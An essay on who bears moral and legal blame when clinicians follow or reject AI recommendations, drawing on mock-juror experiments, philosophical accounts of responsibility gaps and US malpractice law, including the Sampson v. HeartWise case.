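Zeiser's requirement that a decision express a person's own values is also questionable in public services. A caseworker investigating a family is supposed to apply the law and her agency's policy, not her personal values, and a doctor should give a lot of weight to what the patient wants. Zeiser's other requirement, that people can justify their decisions with reasons, suits these jobs better. Being unable to do so is not an excuse, and Zeiser notes that a person who relied on an opaque system may be unable to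 explain a decision and still deserve blame for negligence.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Matthias worried about harm for which nobody could justly be blamed. In practice, people may blame someone anyway, often whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the reputation of its makers.

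Lawton and colleagues, most of them at the University of York or a Bradford hospital, make a similar comparison with a heat sink, the metal part that draws heat away from a computer chip. A clinician becomes a "liability sink" when she absorbs liability for a recommendation that she had no part in producing and can't fully understand. They point to cars for a precedent. In many Tesla collisions, the Autopilot system gave up control less than a second before the first impact, too late for the driver to do anything. (One of the paper's declarations of interest describes its lead author as "a potential liability sink".)

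The term "crumple zone" fits a nurse who gets an alert without the information needed to question it, or a doctor who has to approve 200 recommendations in a morning. It doesn't fit everyone who is close to the harm and gets blamed for it. The charge nurse in the altered Henderson case couldn't use it as a defence, because she had heard about the catheter and could have changed the order. *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability*, a 2026 paper on AI-written clinical notes, suggests that clinicians have a finite "verification budget". Checking the software's output adds to their work, and whoever does the checking is liable for the errors they miss.

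Being careful doesn't always help a doctor decide whether to follow software's advice. Lawton and colleagues observe that she can decide for herself first and then compare her answer with the software's, but this solves the problem only when the two agree. When they disagree, she must still either ignore the software or trust it without being able to question it.

Clinicians may not resist this role. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), physicians maintained that they were ultimately accountable, even though they did not fully control the systems. This attitude can be admirable, but it can also harm them. Lawton and colleagues warn that safety incidents can lead to depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and even suicide among the clinicians involved. Many clinicians cope by learning from what went wrong. That is difficult if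 nobody can explain why the software made its recommendation, and they may decide to switch the software off.

### Moving some of the burden

One way to protect clinicians is to let them make decisions they can understand. Lawton and colleagues suggest that the diabetes system could predict how each treatment would affect blood test results or the risk of a heart attack, and leave the choice to the doctor and patient. They concede that the doctor may still be liable, but think she should be more comfortable accepting liability for a decision in which she had real understanding and agency. However, a wrong prediction can mislead her as badly as a wrong recommendation, and is no easier for her to detect.

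*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* puts more of the duty on companies. It argues that software companies intend to influence patients' care, so they should accept a duty of care like a clinician's and bear moral responsibility if they breach it. The argument from intention is persuasive, but the duties can't be identical, because each party can make checks that the other can't. For example, a doctor can ask a patient whether he skips meals, and a company can retest the software on 10,000 records. Each should answer for the checks it was able to make. Matthias has also moved towards holding companies responsible, telling The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the gap means tackling firms such as Google and Apple.

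Clinicians and companies could also pool the financial risk through insurance, an idea that Lawton and colleagues take from Smith and Fotheringham. Pooling could compensate a patient without a long fight over fault. It wouldn't say who did wrong, and a doctor whom her colleagues quietly blame gets little comfort from a shared premium. (Who has to pay at present is a matter for the law of negligence and defective products.)

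Sharing responsibility could also make clinicians less careful. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with four groups of 24 physicians. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw GPT-5.2's advice, and could revise the diagnosis if the advice differed from it. Three groups first read a statement dividing responsibility between clinicians and the AI's developers.

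| What the physicians were told | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% |
| Full responsibility is yours | 59.6% |
| You share responsibility equally with the developers | 49.6% |
| Responsibility depends on the situation, with cues when you and the AI disagree | 71.7% |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible did not measurably improve their accuracy. Equal sharing may have lowered accuracy, though the difference from the first group could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 19.9 points lower to 0.7 higher). Equal sharing clearly made the physicians' confidence a worse guide to whether they were right.

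The cues raised accuracy by 12.5 points, but the reason is unclear. Physicians in the group with equally shared responsibility revised their answers about as often as those who got the cues, but with much worse results. All three groups also saw a reminder before their final answer, so the wording may have mattered more than the timing. The experiment also doesn't show who deserves blame. If a certain division of blame makes doctors more accurate, that is a reason to announce it, but the division might still be unfair to them.

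### Many hands

When a large organisation does harm, each person may have contributed so little, or known so little about what the others were doing, that none of them seems to deserve much blame. Philosophers and political scientists call this the problem of many hands. Software adds more contributors, most of whom the team never sees, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that ascribing responsibility gets harder as systems become more complex.

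*Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) discusses the breast cancer software as a "digital tumour board", a supplement to the meeting at which surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists agree on a treatment. If its recommendation harms a patient, those who might be responsible include its developers, its supplier, the hospital, and perhaps even earlier patients whose data it was trained on. German hospitals already have a similar problem without software, because the attending physician, the head of the department and the hospital's management may each be responsible for a poor result, depending on their contracts.

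Bleher and Braun call such a situation a diffusion of responsibility, and think a responsibility gap follows when an organisation manages the diffusion badly. Nobody may then act, as when each witness to an accident assumes that another has called an ambulance. If Bleher and Braun are right, a hospital can prevent many gaps by deciding beforehand who checks what. This seems true for duties, but blame will still be undeserved in some cases, because an organisation can assign a check to someone who has no means of carrying it out.

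The comparison with bystanders also shows that how responsible people feel can differ from how responsible they are. If ten people watch a man drown when any of them could have thrown him a rope, each is fully to blame, not just a tenth to blame. In *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, a clinician said that being the only person with access to a patient's risk score would be a major liability. With a care team, it would be less, "or at least it would be on all of us". A smaller liability is different from one that falls on everyone. If the team agrees that one member will phone the patient, the others have less to answer for, but if everybody can see the score and nobody phones, all of them may be at fault.

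Sometimes the fault seems to belong to the group itself, because it did something most of its members opposed. Suppose a tumour board votes separately on whether surgery can remove the tumour and whether the patient is strong enough, and operates only if both votes pass.

| | Can surgery remove it? | Is she strong enough? | Would operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oncologist | Yes | No | No |
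| Radiologist | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Both questions pass by two votes to one, so the board recommends operating, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. Software that combined the answers would produce the same result. If the patient dies, the oncologist and the radiologist can both truthfully say that they thought the operation was a mistake. They aren't fully excused, because each could have objected to the result. But neither of them chose the procedure that turned their doubts into a recommendation to operate.

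Defenders of group responsibility conclude that we can blame an organisation for how it decides, as well as the people in it. A hospital plausibly qualifies because it has lasting procedures, can consider reasons to change them, and has the power to do so. Three people who happen to share a night shift lack these features, so it makes more sense to judge them individually. Critics usually object that a hospital can't feel guilt and that its managers will use it to avoid blame. These objections are a good reason to ask which managers kept the procedure after somebody pointed out the problem, but a weaker reason to hold the radiologist responsible for its design.

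### Could the software itself be to blame?

In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue that some AI systems can deserve blame in a limited sense. They describe a taxi driver who cares only about profit. At night, in a narrow lane, he runs over a man lying in the road because stopping would delay him and nobody will find out. A self-driving taxi with the same goal does the same thing for the same reason. They ask why the taxi would not deserve blame if the driver deserves it for being indifferent to morality.

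They define indifference, or a lack of good will, as a lack of certain basic desires for what is right or good. On their account, an agent is blameworthy if that lack explains its harmful behaviour, and they believe this explanation can be literally true of a machine. They use "blame" to mean only a negative moral judgement and disapproval, without punishment.

Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, reject this kind of view. They hold that a moral agent must be aware that it can decide and must recognise an action as its own, and that no AI system does either. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) likewise argues that AI lacks the consciousness that moral agency requires, so a clinician can't pass her accountability to it. The disagreement is mainly about whether blame requires only a bad motive or also a conscious subject who can understand it.

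Whether software can be blamed matters less in hospitals and charities than one might expect. HEALER's goal leaves out an isolated teenager's need for the training, and on Altehenger and colleagues' account one might try to call that indifference, but its developers chose the goal. Blaming the software needn't excuse them, a common worry that Verdicchio and Perin mention, because two parties can deserve blame for the same harm. Altehenger and colleagues also accept that their kind of blame carries no duty to explain, so the teenager would still need to find a person who could tell her why she wasn't chosen.

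## How jurors, observers and users assign blame

Few negligence cases about medical AI have reached a court, so researchers ask members of the public to judge written cases as jurors would. These mock jurors tend to judge a doctor's mistake more harshly if the software's output had contradicted the doctor's decision.

### A finding that the software flagged

In 2025 Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues published in the journal NEJM AI an experiment with 1,334 US adults. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes the design. Each participant read about a patient or family suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The versions differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong.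 Participants then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as a vote against the radiologist.

| What participants read | Against the radiologist, brain bleed | Against the radiologist, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
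| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Judgments of the radiologist were about 17 points less favorable in the bleed case, and 13 in the cancer case, when the radiologist ignored a correct AI flag than when there was no AI. When the AI also missed the abnormality, judgments were not clearly more favorable than with no AI.

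Hindsight probably explains part of this. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone points out an abnormality on an image, jurors can see it themselves and find it hard to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. An AI flag adds evidence that the abnormality was detectable at the time. Bernstein's explanation, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), is that people often think AI is "magic" and gets everything right.

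Telling participants the AI's error rate made them more lenient toward the radiologist. In the bleed case, the share who sided against the radiologist fell by 24 percentage points when the AI had flagged the bleed and by 16 when the AI had missed it. In the cancer case, the share fell by only 6 and 7 points, which could be due to chance in groups of about 136 people.

Error rates can also mislead jurors about how good an AI is, even when a lawyer quotes them accurately. If half of an AI's flags are right, a flag is a strong reason to look at the scan again, yet telling participants this figure made them more forgiving of a radiologist who had dismissed a flag. Neither the share of flags that are false nor the share of cleared scans that are abnormal shows how many bleeds the AI misses. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags ten of them along with ten normal scans. Half of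 its flags are false and about 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal, but it misses half of all bleeds. If 100 of the 1,000 scans showed a bleed, an AI with the same two error rates would miss only about eight of them.

Despite these results, using AI could lower a radiologist's total legal risk by helping her miss less. Suppose she would miss ten bleeds working alone. If the AI flags six of them and she accepts four of those flags, she misses six bleeds, including two that the AI flagged. If every patient with a missed bleed sued and verdicts followed the mock jurors' votes, she would lose 5.6 cases on average without the AI and 3.5 with it.

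### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

Bernstein and colleagues reused the bleed case in a March 2026 study in Nature Health. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with a possible stroke. The AI correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleed. The patient receives t-PA, a drug that can worsen bleeding, and suffers irreversible brain damage.

The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports the votes of 282 participants. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) found against the radiologist. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result, 74 of 140 (about 53%) did. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out that this second share is close to the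 one in the earlier experiment when the radiologist had used no AI.

The radiologist missed the bleed twice, so the extra reading didn't help this patient. But negligence depends on how carefully someone worked, and an independent first reading is evidence of care. The experiment can't show whether participants valued the independence or just the second look, because none of them read about a radiologist who looked twice after seeing the flag. It also didn't test whether a first reading helps when the AI misses the bleed too.

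A hospital that has its radiologists judge before seeing the AI's output, to guard against automation bias, may therefore also gain some legal protection, provided it records the first reading. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says each practice has to weigh the extra reading time against the lower legal risk.

### Following advice that turns out to be wrong

The radiologists in these cases rejected correct advice, whereas the physicians in Qazi's trial accepted wrong advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) compared the two mistakes in an experiment with 2,000 US adults in March 2020. In the scenario, a hospital's software recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual 4,500 mg. The physician accepts the advice or gives the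 other dose, and the patient comes to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 with American and German adults. They added 248 German physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of juries.

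| Software's advice | Physician's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejects | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose | Accepts | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Rejects | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints one of the physicians' averages as 60.07, on a scale that ends at 7. Its other statistics imply about 6.07.)

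Americans rated a physician's decision as more reasonable when the software supported it and when the dose was standard. In 2020, the software's support added 1.22 points whichever dose the physician gave, and giving the standard dose added 0.68. A physician who rejected advice to give the standard dose had neither advantage and got the lowest rating. When the software recommended the unusual dose, a physician could have only one of the two advantages, so the ratings for accepting and rejecting the advice were much closer. No group rated a physician significantly lower for accepting the software's advice than for rejecting it, although the advice she accepted had harmed the patient.

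The penalty for rejecting standard advice was 0.71 points in the newer American sample, compared with 1.90 in the older one. Attitudes may have changed, or the two survey companies may have recruited different kinds of people. Even the newer answers are about three years old, and many people have used AI a great deal since then.

Nothing in the cancer case suggests that the physician could have noticed the error, whereas the nurse in the altered Henderson case could have, because he had seen the dialysis catheter. Jurors might be much less forgiving of someone who followed an alert despite contrary evidence in front of him, but neither experiment tested this.

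### Blaming the hospital, the software or the victim

Mock jurors in these experiments could judge only the doctor. When people can name several parties, they still name the clinician most often. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey, 77.4% of respondents held the clinician responsible for a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the institution, with many naming more than one. A patient in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* wanted the physician to be responsible: "There has to be a physician behind it." A physician in the same study wanted developers to share responsibility but thought this unlikely to happen.

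According to the University of Cambridge, Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues found that people were also more likely to hold a hospital responsible, complain and consider legal action if AI had been involved in the harm than if a physician had acted alone. The reaction was weaker when physicians actively worked with the AI instead of simply relying on it. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust*, Kim attributes the result to a wider bias against algorithms.

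This finding is compatible with the leniency towards physicians who accept AI advice, because the studies made different comparisons. Choi and Kim compared care with and without AI, while Tobia and colleagues compared two physicians who both had it. A person can resent a hospital for introducing AI and still think a doctor was foolish to ignore its advice.

Some people blame the software itself, which raises the question of where that blame should go when a court can't hold software liable. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this with 199 US mock jurors. Each juror judged two of four cases involving generative AI, such as a weight-loss plan or the deletion of a company's data. None of the cases involved a clinician. The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the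 AI. After learning that the AI was not a legal person, they divided the fault again without it.

In the first round, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Three of them happened to start with the same division, but they moved the AI's share in different ways:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second round, one participant | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
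| Second round, another | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second round, a third | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant moved all of the AI's fault to the company. The next raised everyone's share in proportion. The last raised the victim's and the user's shares so much that the company ended up with less fault than before.

In 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user took on some of its share. Much of that was proportional, like the 12–47–41 division, but in 27% the victim or the user received more than a proportional increase. This affects victims' compensation, because American courts commonly reduce it by the victim's share of the fault, and under some rules a victim with any fault gets nothing. Participants whom Nguyen and colleagues told about rules with such cut-offs rarely changed their division enough to cross one.

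Participants generally assigned fault in line with their answers about whether each party caused the harm and whether it had a duty and the ability to prevent it. These conditions are much like the ones philosophers use. Among parties who had caused the harm unintentionally, the one with more of a duty or ability to prevent it received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with the 58% expected if the shares were randomly shuffled. But parties with identical answers often got quite different shares, so a jury's percentages are better evidence of which party was more at fault than of the size of the difference.

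Little research shows how blame shifts as software takes over more of a decision. Dina, Tent and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistance to Autonomy*, plan to measure this by asking roughly 300 Romanian adults to judge four versions of facial surgery planning. These range from one in which the AI only helps to analyse images to one in which it draws up a plan that the surgeon rarely changes.

### Blame inside the team

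In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report four experiments about bank lending in which participants blamed the worker more than the software for a shared mistake. Participants read that a team of two, either two employees or an employee and an AI, had made a mistake such as discriminating against loan applicants. They were not told which member had caused it, and used sliders to divide responsibility between the two.

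In one experiment, 602 observers gave the employee about 65 out of 100 points of responsibility when the partner was an AI and 51 to 54 when the partner was human. People who imagined being the employee also took more responsibility when their partner was an AI, though not always most of it. In three experiments, they gave themselves an average of 48, 59 and 56 points with an AI, compared with 41, 48 and 45 with a colleague.

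Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see an AI as less autonomous, a perception that statistically accounted for slightly less than half of the effect. But they measured perceived autonomy after participants had assigned responsibility, so someone who had just blamed the employee may have described the AI as less free to justify that choice. The researchers also did not preregister their plans, and a bank clerk's mistake is very different from a nurse's. If the pattern holds in hospitals, though, a nurse who shares an unexplained error with software would get more blame than one who shares it with a colleague, which would bring her closer to being what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

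How responsible people feel also depends on the options the software leaves them. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. The drone got into trouble on each of ten flights, and the person had seven seconds to choose what to do. The screen listed six actions, but for some participants an AI had blocked those it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

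People whom the AI left with only one action felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference, and the number of actions did not change how responsible people thought the developer was. Decisions became more accurate only with a single action, so the design that prevented the most crashes also made people feel least responsible.

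In the tenth flight, every action led to a crash. People with six actions to choose from couldn't have prevented it any more than people with one, but they didn't know that. People may therefore feel responsible simply because they seemed to have a choice, even if none of the options would have helped. Faas and colleagues warn designers against offering such "pseudo-choices". If a sepsis screen let a nurse choose between two infusion rates when the patient should have neither, she might feel guilty for harm that she couldn't have avoided by choosing the other rate.

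Telling people about responsibility can also change how they see their own part. Liu and Wu told some physicians that they shared responsibility equally with developers, and those physicians claimed less of the credit for the diagnoses. Physicians who received cues when they disagreed with the AI also claimed less credit, yet their accuracy rose. Claiming less credit evidently does not have to make people careless, though Liu and Wu did not ask how responsible anyone felt.

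### Blaming the wrong advice

The drone overseers saw each crash straight away, but a caseworker may learn only months later that a decision went badly, after many other decisions have also affected the family. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied how people learn from delayed results in a naval battle game. Each of 26 players divided five aircraft between attack and defence over seven minutes, with one AI advising on each. Players could follow the running score, but it reflected many earlier decisions at once.

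The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players did best when they sent out defenders late and gradually, but the defence AI recommended sending several at once as soon as enemies arrived. After a bad game, players often kept the same approach to defence and delayed their attack instead, which made much less difference to the score.

Parakh and Feigh infer misplaced blame from what players changed, but some players may have delayed the attack for other reasons. With 26 people, the finding is only suggestive. Hospitals still have the same problem when one program recommends a drug, another recommends a dose of fluids, and the patient gets worse two days later. Staff who suspect the wrong program may stop following its good advice and keep following the other program's bad advice.

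### The incentive to agree or order another test

A doctor who knows how mock jurors vote has a reason to avoid disagreeing with software. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, describes the danger in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." When doctors avoid disagreeing for this reason, patients bear the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests, which everyone pays for.

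Ordering tests mainly to avoid blame is a form of defensive medicine, which was common long before AI. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices* cites an estimate that about three-quarters of physicians worldwide practise it in some form. Some doctors expect AI to add to it. One British general practitioner surveyed for *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine* feared that patients would sue "for not doing a million tests that ChatGPT suggested". Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about their legal position if their assessment of a psychiatric patient differed from the software's.

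Suppose a radiologist looks carefully at flagged scans, sees nothing, and estimates a 2% chance that each flag is right. If she orders a follow-up test for 100 such patients, she will find two abnormalities, and 98 people will have a test they didn't need. That is probably worthwhile for a brain bleed, but it may not be for a harmless-looking spot on a lung.

The mock juries give a rough idea of how much the legal risk might change her decision. In the bleed case, participants were 1.3 times as likely to find against a radiologist who had ignored a flag as against one who had used no AI. If losing a lawsuit were her only concern, and a 2% risk would justify a test without a flag, about 1.5% would justify it with one. This change is modest for one patient but could add many tests across a health service. The real effect could be larger, because a saved flag may also encourage patients to sue.

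None of these mock juries judged a doctor whose patient was harmed by a needless test, so their results show only the legal risk of doing too little. The legal incentive also depends on whether the AI flags a scan as abnormal or clears it. An AI's agreement that a scan was normal gave the radiologist no clear protection, so it is a poor legal reason to skip a test the radiologist thinks necessary.

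Doctors could also avoid the problem by not consulting the software. In the mathematical model in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), a physician either does not use the AI for a patient or follows whatever it recommends. A physician who behaved this way would make little use of the software as a second opinion.

Others may be tempted not to record a disagreement with the AI. One of ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried that documenting whether they had accepted or rejected AI advice could affect their liability. Hospitals that want honest records will have to address that fear, and could do so with guidelines on when a clinician may dismiss a flag. Another of the ten said that following institutional guidelines "protects you from liability". Guidelines would also mean that doctors don't have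 to work out alone how far to trust each product. Christopher Myers of the Carey Business School, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), compares expecting them to do so to asking pilots to design their aircraft while flying it.

### How far written cases can be trusted

The differences between versions of a written case are more reliable than the percentages. Because researchers assign the versions at random, a 22-point difference between one reading and two is good evidence that the first reading mattered to the participants. The percentages don't establish that three in four real juries would find against a radiologist who had read the scan once.

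In a trial, jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides, who might explain why a bleed was hard to see or why doctors often dismiss that program's flags. In a short written case, the AI's flag is one of the few facts available, which probably exaggerates its influence. Tobia and colleagues also tested only a single cancer case, as did Tacconelli and colleagues, so their results may not apply to an emergency or a familiar drug. The German physicians worked at academic hospitals and may have had less experience with malpractice cases than court-appointed experts.

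Deliberation could make the differences larger or smaller. If 12 jurors voted independently in the same proportions as Bernstein's participants, at least seven would side with the patient 92% of the time when the radiologist had ignored a flag, compared with 56% when there was no AI. The 17-point gap between individual participants would become a 36-point gap between juries. But jurors persuade one another, and many courts require more than a bare majority, so an experiment with deliberating groups would be much better evidence than this calculation.

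All of these cases also begin after the patient has been harmed, so they can show how people judge a doctor who ignored a correct flag, but not how often a doctor will be in that position. Tobia and colleagues make the same point about a physician who is confident that the software's standard advice will hurt her patient. Accepting the advice might make her easier to defend in court, but she should reject it if the harm is likely enough.

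## Who is liable when a clinician acts on a recommendation

A mock juror only has to say whether a doctor was at fault. A patient who sues has to prove the fault, prove that it caused the injury, and pick the right party to sue. Take the man with diabetes whose doctor accepted the software's recommendation of insulin, and suppose that low blood sugar left him with brain damage. He could sue the doctor, the hospital that bought the software, and the company that developed it. In the United States, the details vary from state to state, but the claims generally look like this:

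| Claim | What he must prove | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, against the doctor | She gave worse care than a competent doctor would have, and this caused the injury | A competent doctor would have done the same |
| Negligence, against the hospital | It chose, set up or monitored the software carelessly, and this caused the injury | The hospital could not have discovered the problem |
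| Product liability, against the developer | The software was defective, and the defect caused the injury | He can't find out how the software works, or can't show that a better version would have spared him |

### The claim against the doctor

The standard of care is what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would do in the same circumstances. Expert witnesses usually explain this standard to the court, and the patient has to show that the doctor more likely than not fell short of it.

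The software's recommendation is one of the circumstances considered in judging the doctor's care, but it doesn't set the standard. If the man often skips meals and the doctor never asked, an expert could testify that competent doctors ask about meals before starting insulin, whatever the software recommends. The man would also have to prove that asking would have changed the outcome. If he would have told her that he ate regularly, his claim probably fails, even though she was careless not to ask.

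The patient's claim is weaker if the recommendation was wrong because the software is less accurate for people of his ethnic background, and nobody had told the doctor. In that case, a competent colleague would have made the same mistake. But according to the AMA, which opposed the provision, a federal anti-discrimination rule requires American physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and mitigate discriminatory harm from algorithms. It is unclear what effort is reasonable for someone who can't inspect the software.

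A doctor who rejects the recommendation is judged by the same standard. If she keeps the man on tablets and high blood sugar damages his eyes, he has to show that a competent doctor would have prescribed insulin. The software's output supports his case, and mock jurors gave such output a lot of weight. But she could defend her decision with her note that his hands shake too much for injections.

The standard of care also changes as medical practice changes. Once most specialists use a tool, a doctor who doesn't use it may have to explain why. An AMA brief on state policy lists liability for the "use or non-use" of AI as an open question. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* summarises an article in which the law professor Nicholson Price and colleagues advised doctors to learn when an algorithm is suitable and how much confidence to place in it. A doctor who has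 done this can at least explain her choice to a court.

Professional guidance can also shape the standard. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), an opinion article in the medical journal JAMA, discusses recommendations from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. A doctor could cite these recommendations to argue that her organisation is responsible, which might reduce or remove her liability. The article warns that the same guidance can put hospitals in a difficult position.

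### The claim against the hospital

One way a patient can hold the hospital liable is through vicarious liability, which makes the hospital pay for its employees' negligence. This usually covers nurses, but many doctors in American hospitals are independent contractors, and the hospital may then argue that it isn't liable for their negligence.

The patient can also claim that the hospital itself was negligent. In the altered Henderson case, this might be the woman's best claim. The alert could have been reasonable, since she may well have had sepsis, but the hospital's protocol turned it into an order for fluids and made no exception for patients on dialysis. She would need to prove that a careful hospital would have written the protocol differently and that she would then have escaped harm. She wouldn't need to prove anything about the software's design.

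The man with diabetes has a harder task. He would argue that the hospital should have tested the software on patients like him, or noticed its mistakes. Suppose the software gives wrong advice to 9% of patients in his ethnic group, and a properly tested version would do so for 5%. A hospital that treats 20 such patients a year would expect about two errors instead of one, and could easily attribute the extra error to chance. A developer that collects results for 2,000 of them would expect 180 instead of 100, too large a difference to be chance. The hospital's best defence is therefore that only the developer could have seen the pattern. That defence is weaker if doctors complained and nobody passed their complaints on.

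Brian Anderson, the head of the Coalition for Health AI, says that care providers are liable in most states when something goes wrong with an AI tool (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). He also describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control and be responsible for software agents. Hospitals worry that agents will act without a clinician knowing why, or will leave protected systems and expose patients' records.

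### The claim against the developer

A product liability claim is in principle easier for the patient to win, because he often doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. He has to show that the product was defective, either in its design or because the company failed to warn of a danger. But American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Many states require a patient who challenges the design to describe a reasonable alternative. And a company that gave the doctor an adequate warning generally doesn't have to warn the patient too.

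Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, expects patients to have trouble getting information about how the software works, proposing a better design, and proving that the software caused a bad outcome.

The figures for the man's ethnic group show how causation can defeat a good claim. For every 1,000 patients in the group, the flawed version makes 90 errors and the better version would make 50. If the better version adds no errors of its own, the flaw is behind 40 of the 90. The chance that it caused any particular error is

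(r₁ − r₀)/r₁ = (90 − 50)/90 = 44%,

where r₁ is the number of errors with the flaw and r₀ the number without it. The man needs more than 50%, so these figures alone won't do. The share passes one half only when the flaw more than doubles the error rate. A company could thus cause 40 wrong recommendations that no patient can trace to it.

Much better evidence than the statistics may be available, because software, unlike a doctor, can repeat a decision exactly. If the hospital kept the man's data and the developer kept the old version of the software, an expert could run his record through a corrected version and see whether it still recommends insulin. A court would have to order the developer to hand over the old version.

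### The HeartWise decision

In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, 29, went to Isaac Health, a clinic in Albertville, Alabama. His father had died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know who had inherited it. The clinic gave Sampson a battery of heart tests under licence from a company called HeartWise and sent the measurements to HeartWise's headquarters in Texas. Employees there entered them into software, which compared them with set protocols and marked each result "normal" or "abnormal".

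The software marked Sampson's heart ultrasound as normal. HeartWise apparently received only the measurements, not the images, and one of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody interpreted the images before Sampson died. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him in substance that he had "a clean bill of health". He collapsed less than three weeks later and died of an inherited heart condition.

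His widow, Alicia, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The trial court ruled for all of them without a trial. In 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court reversed part of that ruling in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al.* (Justia), but left in place the ruling for HeartWise on negligence.

In the Axios article *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, Bettelheim (2026) attributes this result to the licence, which left final medical decisions to doctors. The licence is part of the explanation, since under clause 2.4 the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". Alicia Sampson argued that HeartWise owed patients a duty despite this clause, because a mistake in its report could foreseeably hurt them. She relied on an earlier case in which a hotel vending machine electrocuted a child, and the distributor's contract with the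 hotel did not stop the parents from suing the distributor.

The court agreed that a mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient, but it used the licence to decide which mistakes would be HeartWise's responsibility. The company had to supply the software with accurate protocols, enter the data correctly and send back the report. The doctors had to interpret scans, diagnose patients and refer them to specialists, and the failures described in the complaint were in those tasks.

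The plaintiff neither claimed nor had evidence that HeartWise entered the data wrongly or that its protocols were inaccurate, and her complaint did not challenge the programme's design. Her own cardiology expert said the programme was built for people in their fifties and blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through it. The court also reasoned that her allegations concerned medical care and so fell under Alabama's medical liability law, which she had conceded doesn't apply to HeartWise.

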